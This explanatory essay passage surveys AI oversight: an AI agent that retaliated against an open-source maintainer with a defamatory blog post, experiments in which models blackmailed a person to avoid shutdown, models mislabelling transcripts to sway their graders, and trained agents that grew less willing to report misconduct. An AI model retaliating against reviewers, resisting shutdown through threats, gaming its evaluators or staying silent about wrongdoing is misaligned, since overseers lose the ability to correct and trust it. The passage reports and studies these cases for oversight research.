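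In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make the software faster, and Shambaugh rejected it under that rule. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a blog post attacking him by name, accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". Shambaugh (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent also presented invented details as fact. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) dates the attack to 11 February.

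The agent listed its next steps in a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). They included watching whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down", considering an appeal to the project's other maintainers, and recording future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights".

Shambaugh was acting as an overseer, and a public attack over a refusal counts as retaliation. But the agent had no power over his position, unlike a factory manager who can end an inspector's contract. It could only try to damage his reputation and make the work unpleasant.

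### The operator's part

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an AI model a personality, its own accounts and broad permission to act. Its operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it. The operator said supervision consisted of messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". When the agent passed on criticism of its post, the operator told it to act more professionally. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

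The operator released the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to push back, not to let people or other AI systems bully it, and not to be an asshole. It contained no instruction to attack anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the combative lines had appeared, so it is unclear who wrote them.

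Nobody has been able to verify this version of events. Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. His best evidence of autonomy is that the account was active for 59 hours without a break, a period that included the proposed change, the attack and a later apology. But the attack took only an hour or two, and Shambaugh accepts that someone could have been directing the agent for part of the 59 hours.

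404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and warns that people are overhyping such agents, citing Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where much of the activity clearly came from humans.

Shambaugh thinks that whether the operator ordered the attack makes little difference to future victims, since harassment now takes little effort either way. The question matters more for judging AI systems. If the operator ordered it, then a person used a new tool to harass a reviewer, and the case provides little evidence about what an agent will do to an evaluator when left alone.

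### Whether the attack worked

The attack did not get the code accepted. After further discussion, the maintainers decided that the speed gain was too fragile and depended too much on the particular machine. Shambaugh also explained that they had reserved the task for beginners to learn from. He had spent longer describing the problem than it would have taken him to fix it. The project's rule about human contributors still stood when he wrote this.

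Shambaugh didn't leave either. In March he told an interviewer that he was more excited about volunteering than before and that the post had not bothered him personally (Weiss 2026, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*). He did not consider it libellous. The agent apologised soon after the attack but left the post online, and it kept proposing changes to other projects until it went offline.

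The post persuaded some readers. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to its post without his reply or the full discussion. The technology site Ars Technica then published an article about the affair containing quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented, and later retracted the article.

Other reviewers may be easier to intimidate. Shambaugh knew enough about the technology to realise that the post probably didn't come from a furious person, and told Weiss he had been lucky that the agent identified itself as an AI. A reviewer with a secret to keep, or without the backing of a large project, might approve the next change to avoid trouble.

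One maintainer's response can't show whether the attack had a chilling effect on others. A researcher could look for this effect by checking whether maintainers at similar projects became more likely to accept code from AI agents after February 2026. Such projects usually keep refused proposals public, so this comparison is easier to make than one of factory inspectors. But the quality of AI-written code has also been changing, so the researcher would have to judge whether the accepted changes were good enough to accept.

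### Threats in invented situations

In tests, there is no doubt about who gave the orders, because the researchers know exactly what they told the model. In 2025 Anthropic published experiments on models from many developers. In the best-known scenario, an AI agent was about to be shut down and replaced, and had discovered that the person responsible was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless the person called off the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the person in up to 96 percent of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

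This percentage can't be used to estimate how often AI agents threaten people, because the company, the affair and the planned shutdown were fictional, and Anthropic called the scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely. The experiment does show that a model could recognise a threat as a way to influence the person deciding its future, and would make that threat without being told to.

Anthropic reports that no Claude model has resorted to blackmail in this test since Claude Haiku 4.5. It thinks the behaviour probably came from the early stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, rather than from later training accidentally rewarding threats. Later safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, which did little to correct the model's behaviour when it had tools and a task.

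Later experiments give a reason to be careful with perfect scores. Anthropic trained a model on situations very similar to its tests, using only responses in which the model had resisted temptation. Misbehaviour fell from 22 to 15 percent. When researchers rewrote the responses to include reasoning about ethics, it fell to 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations worked equally well, even though in these the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice.

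Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a near-zero blackmail rate after training on situations like the test, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models. A model can therefore learn to pass a particular test without becoming equally safe elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges that its methods can't yet rule out that Claude would take catastrophic action on its own in some situations.

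### How tired reviewers could train an AI system

Many AI agents ask their user for permission before they do something important. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this safeguard can wear out the people it depends on, and that training may then make the problem worse.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to update a company's billing software, and the agent requests permission 40 times. The programmer reads the first few requests closely, finds nothing wrong, and approves the rest after a glance. The agent's developer records a satisfied user and a finished task, so training rewards the agent's behaviour. Later versions produce more of whatever won approval, such as confident summaries and simple plans that leave out awkward details, which the next programmer finds even easier to approve without close reading.

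This outcome can arise without anyone wanting it, whenever a developer measures approval but needs well-checked work. Mitchell and colleagues call it a "potential" loop, and the evidence for its parts varies.

| Link in the loop | Evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite |
|---|---|
| Long use makes reviewers less attentive | Research on other automated systems, early studies of AI users, and users' own accounts |
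| Inattentive reviewers approve bad work | Studies in which people accept wrong suggestions, or take fluent writing as a sign of accuracy |
| Developers count approval as success | Common use of human ratings in training and of user behaviour in evaluation |
| Training then favours work that is easy to approve | Indirect: users prefer and trust models that flatter them |
| This makes the next reviewers less attentive | No direct test |

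The evidence on reviewers is the strongest, although much of it comes from other kinds of automation. One study of AI coding agents found that even experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed automated tests. Some other findings are less relevant. For example, an early study measured weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI model, but this does not show that they would miss a dangerous action.

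The greatest uncertainty is what developers do with approvals from tired users. A developer that trained only on ratings from rested, paid specialists would break the feedback loop, even if its customers approved everything. A full test would have to follow one system through several rounds of training and measure its output and its reviewers' attention after each one.

To see when the loop would start to matter, suppose an agent can describe a plan carefully, including its risks, or smoothly, leaving them out. Alert reviewers approve 80 percent of careful plans and 50 percent of smooth ones. Tired reviewers approve 60 percent of careful plans, because these take effort to read, and 90 percent of smooth ones.

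| Share of reviews by tired people | Careful plans approved | Smooth plans approved |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 74% | 62% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 68% | 74% |

With these invented numbers, training on approval favours careful plans until half of the reviews come from tired people, and smooth plans after that. If smooth plans also make reviewers less attentive, then once the system crosses the halfway point, it will tend to move further past it.

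Oversight could shift toward hasty reviewers without anyone leaving. If there are equal numbers of careful reviewers, who make 10 decisions an hour, and hasty ones, who make 100, the hasty reviewers supply 91 percent of the decisions. A developer that gives every decision equal weight has in effect selected hasty reviewers. It could reduce this effect by giving each reviewer equal weight instead.

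These reviewers can approve bad work without fearing retaliation, because they have stopped noticing what is wrong with it. Protecting them from retaliation would therefore not help them.

### Keeping reviewers alert

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. A reviewer who misses several might need a break, different work or more training. The planted errors provide a correct answer to check the overseer's report against, as the repeat measurements of pollution did in Gujarat. A developer could also stop training on the approvals of reviewers who missed the planted errors.

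Mitchell and colleagues also propose that reviewers record their own opinion before they see the AI's recommendation. This would also help with Prendergast's yes-men problem, since reviewers can't shift their opinion towards a recommendation they haven't seen. They want reviewers to have no stake in approving the work, and employers to drop productivity targets that penalize careful reading.

Rotation is also recommended for people who review AI work, but unlike the rotation of company auditors, it is meant to prevent fatigue and preserve their skills. Reviewers move between tasks or work without AI for a while. This does nothing about reviewers who want to please the AI's developer.

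These ideas come from research on automation and human-computer interaction, and the paper doesn't test them on AI agents. They also have drawbacks. Timing each approval is workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the records to judge staff performance. Reviewers who know they are being timed may learn to wait 20 seconds before clicking. There is also early evidence that users dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

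One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas a person overseeing an agent has to authorise actions partway through a long plan. That difference makes the reviewer's task harder, but people may still be able to learn it. Only studies that follow the same reviewers for months or years could show whether they do.

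Developers can also have AI models judge some of the output. This gives tired human reviewers less to do, but it reduces human correction in training and makes the result depend on how the judging models behave.

### AI systems as one another's overseers

When a developer uses one model to grade another, the grading model's errors can affect what the other learns. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested models from six developers in simulated workplaces. In some simulations, models mislabelled transcripts to influence later outcomes. The researchers searched for striking failures and adjusted the scenarios until they found them. They ran each scenario 20 times per model, which can show that a behaviour recurs but not which model is worst.

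A model can also become less willing to report without apparently aiming to influence its evaluators. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents to work together as a small company with a chief executive and up to eight specialists. All the agents ran on copies of the same model, so they differed only in their instructions and in what they had read and done. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards behaviour that has earned a reward. Every agent received the same reward, based on what the whole company achieved before a time limit.

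Zarov and colleagues tested the model in three invented scenarios at ten points in training, from step 50 to step 200, with 30 runs each time. In the first, the agents could take control from a human committee, petition it, or send concerns to an independent inspector general. In the second, managers wanted engineers to sign a doctored safety report on a product that could catch fire, and the engineers could tell a regulator. In the third, fellow agents pressed the model to join a cyberattack to get credit for a task that nobody could solve, and the model could alert the evaluation team.

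The cyberattack resembled the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. According to Zarov and colleagues, the agents in the real incident coordinated through an improvised message board, and none alerted a human.

| Scenario | Refused the harmful act | Reported at step 50 | Lowest later result | Reported at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control from humans | All runs | 100% | 7% or less, from step 100 | 7% or less |
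| Doctored safety report | At least 99% of engineers | 68% | 36–38%, at steps 165–170 | 53% |
| Cyberattack | All runs | 77% | 0%, from step 186 | 0% |

The figures for the doctored report are shares of individual engineers, while the others are shares of runs in which at least one agent reported. The takeover scenario figures cover reports to the inspector general at step 50, and to either the inspector general or the committee from step 100.

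The model kept refusing to do harm but became much less likely to tell a human that something was wrong. A developer that tested only for refusals would have seen nearly perfect results throughout.

These measurements of strictness are unusually good because the researchers put the same problem into every run. The agents also wrote out their reasoning. Until step 180, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluation team in 97 to 100 percent of the cyberattack runs, although by then hardly any did so. By step 200, that share had fallen to 70 percent.

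Reporting did not decline steadily in the doctored report case. It rose from its low point to 68 percent at step 190, then fell to 53 percent at step 200. The difference between steps 50 and 200 was not statistically significant.

### Why the agents reported less

Nobody retaliated against the Avalon agents for reporting, so fear of punishment doesn't explain the decline. Zarov and colleagues suggest that the agents stopped reporting because training never rewarded them for telling anyone outside the company. Reporting also took time they could have spent on work that was rewarded. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

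The study didn't train a single agent with the same tasks and computing power, so we can't tell whether the shared reward caused the decline or whether any similar training would have done so. Zarov and colleagues cite earlier research in which single agents also blew the whistle less often when tasks were more complex or other options were available. The results come from one fairly small model. They begin at step 50, so they don't show how often the model reported before this training started.

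In the cyberattack scenario, from step 186 onward, the fellow agents that applied the pressure ran on a different version of the model. This change can't explain most of the decline, because reports had already fallen to between 0 and 3 percent by step 150.

While reports to outsiders declined, the share of training runs in which an agent reviewed a colleague's work rose from 40 to 67 percent. Some of these reviews were good. In one, the reviewer recalculated a design that a colleague had reported as successful and found that it failed every optical requirement. The shared reward gave agents a reason to catch mistakes that would hurt the company's result, but no comparable reason to report the company's misconduct to outsiders.

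Zarov and colleagues plan to experiment with rewarding external reports. The same model's behaviour in a public-goods game suggests that such incentives could matter. Without fines, its contributions fell from 81 percent of the available tokens at step 100 to 31 percent at step 150, then partly recovered. With fines, they stayed between 94 and 97 percent.

A model rewarded for every report may start to report harmless behaviour. In a simulated fishery, the Avalon agents took close to the sustainable catch at every stage and never used the reporting authority, which was reasonable because they had little to report. Training for strictness would need innocent cases like this one as well as planted violations.

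The Avalon agents did not choose their evaluators or try to change them. The experiment therefore shows how training for one purpose can make AI overseers quieter, but it did not test whether an AI system would deliberately select lenient overseers.

### How AI overseers differ from human ones

The distinction between replacing overseers and changing their behaviour is less clear for AI. A model that a developer has trained further could be described as the same overseer behaving differently or as a new overseer. A frightened inspector may speak up again once the threat ends, but an AI model that has learned not to report doesn't start reporting again just because its training stops.

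However, a developer can keep an exact copy of the earlier version and needs only that file to put it back to work, whereas the dismissed inspectors general needed a court order and failed to get one. The Avalon researchers could use the version from step 50 to watch the one from step 200 and see whether the older version reported more.

The older version will usually be less capable, so it may miss problems that its successor would understand. Avalon's average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3 percent before reinforcement learning to 51.8 percent at step 200, and gaps between a developer's successive flagship models can be much larger. If only the developer keeps the old version, the strict overseer returns only if the developer it oversees allows it. An outside evaluator with its own copy could run the comparison itself.

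Frozen copies of a model also make tests more informative. A researcher can show the model the same planted fault 30 times without it remembering earlier attempts, then change one detail and repeat the test. Human auditors can't be tested this way because they would recognise the case.

Models sometimes suspect they are being tested, which makes good results less reassuring. In one scenario that Lynch and colleagues ran, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked in 12 of 20 runs that the situation might be an evaluation. Models from other developers did so in at most 2 of 20. Planted faults can still be effective, as the random backchecks in Gujarat were, if they are mixed in with ordinary work and the model can't tell them apart.

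The main weakness of AI overseers is that copies of a model tend to fail together. Suppose ten human inspectors each independently have a 40 percent chance of missing a violation. The chance that all ten miss it is about one in 10,000. If ten copies of a model share the same blind spot, the chance that they all miss it could be as high as 40 percent. Different instructions will make the copies vary somewhat, but in the takeover scenario, from step 100 onward, at least 93 percent of runs still produced no report even with eight agents in each run.

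A body of human overseers also usually changes gradually. In the earlier factory example, many strict inspectors remained to object after ten years of dismissals. In the Avalon takeover scenario, reports fell from 100 percent of runs to 7 percent or less within 50 training steps, and no stricter overseers remained. A developer that adjusts a monitoring model to raise fewer false alarms could accidentally remove true ones in the same way, everywhere it uses that model. It could also do this deliberately, without any dismissals for others to notice.

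Using AI overseers from several developers, along with some humans, would make a shared failure less likely. The models may still have common weaknesses, since companies train them on much of the same text and by similar methods. Measuring how often the models miss the same planted faults would show how independent they are.

Test results for AI overseers can also go out of date quickly. In the doctored-report scenario, fewer than 40 percent of Avalon's engineers told the regulator at step 170, but 68 percent did so at step 190. Testing either version would have been misleading about the other, so each new version needs testing before it replaces the last.
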